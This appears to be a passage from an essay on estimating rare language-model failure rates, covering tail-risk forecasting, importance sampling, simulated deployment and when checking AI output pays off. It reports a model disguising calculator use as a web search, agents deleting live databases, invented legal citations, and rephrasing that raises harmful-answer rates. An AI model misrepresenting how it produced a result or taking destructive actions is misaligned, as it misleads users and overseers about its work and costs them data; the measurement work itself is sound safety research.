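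A company that keeps its users' conversations can calculate the actual rate of a failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. An AI grader found this in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses. Someone who gets 2,500 responses a year would encounter it about once a year and probably not notice, because the result looks like it came from a search.

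### Estimating a failure rate without waiting for the failure

Testers also need to know about failures too rare to appear in their tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly Anthropic researchers, try to predict such failures from a small test in which none occurred.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on the randomness in how models write. The same query can produce a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. They call the chance that a query produces a bad answer its elicitation probability. A query that has never produced a bad answer may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. Researchers can estimate this probability by repeating the query or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

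Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, so much of the danger comes from a few unusually risky ones. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries gives a rough value for Q(100) and Q(1,000), but it contains too few queries to show Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues found that the risk of the worst queries grows in a regular way:

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

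They estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test, then calculate Q for a much larger n. In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of queries have at least a 0.1% chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1% chance. Then −ln Q falls by a third with each tenfold increase in n:

| Riskiest queries | −ln Q | Chance of a bad answer, at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
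| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% | Forecast |

If users sent 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one of them to have roughly a 13% chance of getting a bad answer, although the worst query in the test had about a 1% chance. Small risks also add up. If each of the 100,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer would still be 63%.

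Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries, instead of only the riskiest, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

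A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer who has seen no failures may otherwise have only an upper bound on the failure rate. More seriously, the method assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, but users change what they ask, and some deliberately search for weak points. The forecast also depends on just ten queries, so a different test set could change it. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence because this requires little computation, but real failures can take many forms.

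In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address the last of these problems with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives bad answers more often, and collect its answers. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular bad answer, that answer counts as only a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, they can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many answers to do the same. The method also worked for invented facts, but that test covered only two small models and 20 leading questions.

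Angell and colleagues' results show that one good answer proves little. When they took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they took 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Rephrasing one request also raised another model's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. If invented citations are as sensitive to wording, a colleague who words a lawyer's question differently may not get the same good result.

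Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the inside of the model. So does the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), which devotes more of the testing to half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and responses, and used as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. But a computer generates the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the failure happens in real use. For tasks that models almost always get right, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) searches for the inputs most likely to cause errors, and can measure error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% to within about 1% of their value.

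Williams and colleagues forecast a new model's failure rates by having it write the next response in real ChatGPT conversations and counting the failures, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst miss was the disguised calculator use, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses when the real rate was 35.2, mainly because their test setup differed from the real product. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better for behaviours that changed substantially. The method also can't reliably find the rarest failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it.

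### How the cost of a failure decides how much to check

A user doesn't need an exact failure rate to decide whether to check. If a failure has probability p and costs L, and a check costs c and catches a share d of failures, checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs $10 of someone's time and catches every error. The failure rate at which she can stop checking then depends on the cost of a mistake:

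| Cost of one failure | Checking pays if the failure rate is above | Clean, checked uses needed to bring the upper bound that low |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | About 30 |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

A few weeks of use can justify trust when mistakes are minor, but almost nobody will ever have a long enough record to justify it when mistakes are serious. Invented citations belong in the second row of the table or lower. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a case over fictitious citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs. Bot Mutiny describes a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling.

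A lawyer with strong outside evidence of a low failure rate could reasonably stop checking sooner, because the decision depends on her best estimate of that rate and not on its upper bound. But she should count her client's losses as well as her own risk of a penalty. Otherwise she will check too little, because she is penalized only if somebody notices an error, while her client may rely on bad advice that never reaches a court.

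Checking works less well for agents. An agent can issue hundreds of commands in a session, so reading them all takes up much of the time the agent saves. Grigorev's experience also suggests that d can be well below 1 even when the user reads the right command. Reducing L is often easier. If an agent deletes a live database once in 10,000 sessions and the loss costs $500,000, the expected loss is $50 per session. If a backup lets the owner recover for $1,000, the expected loss falls to 10 cents, even though the agent is no more reliable.

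Crane recommends keeping backups in a separate place, limiting credentials to the task at hand, and requiring a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours. These measures help even when nobody knows the failure rate. But they can also fail unnoticed, as Crane's backups did, so a user should delete a test database and try to restore it before relying on them.
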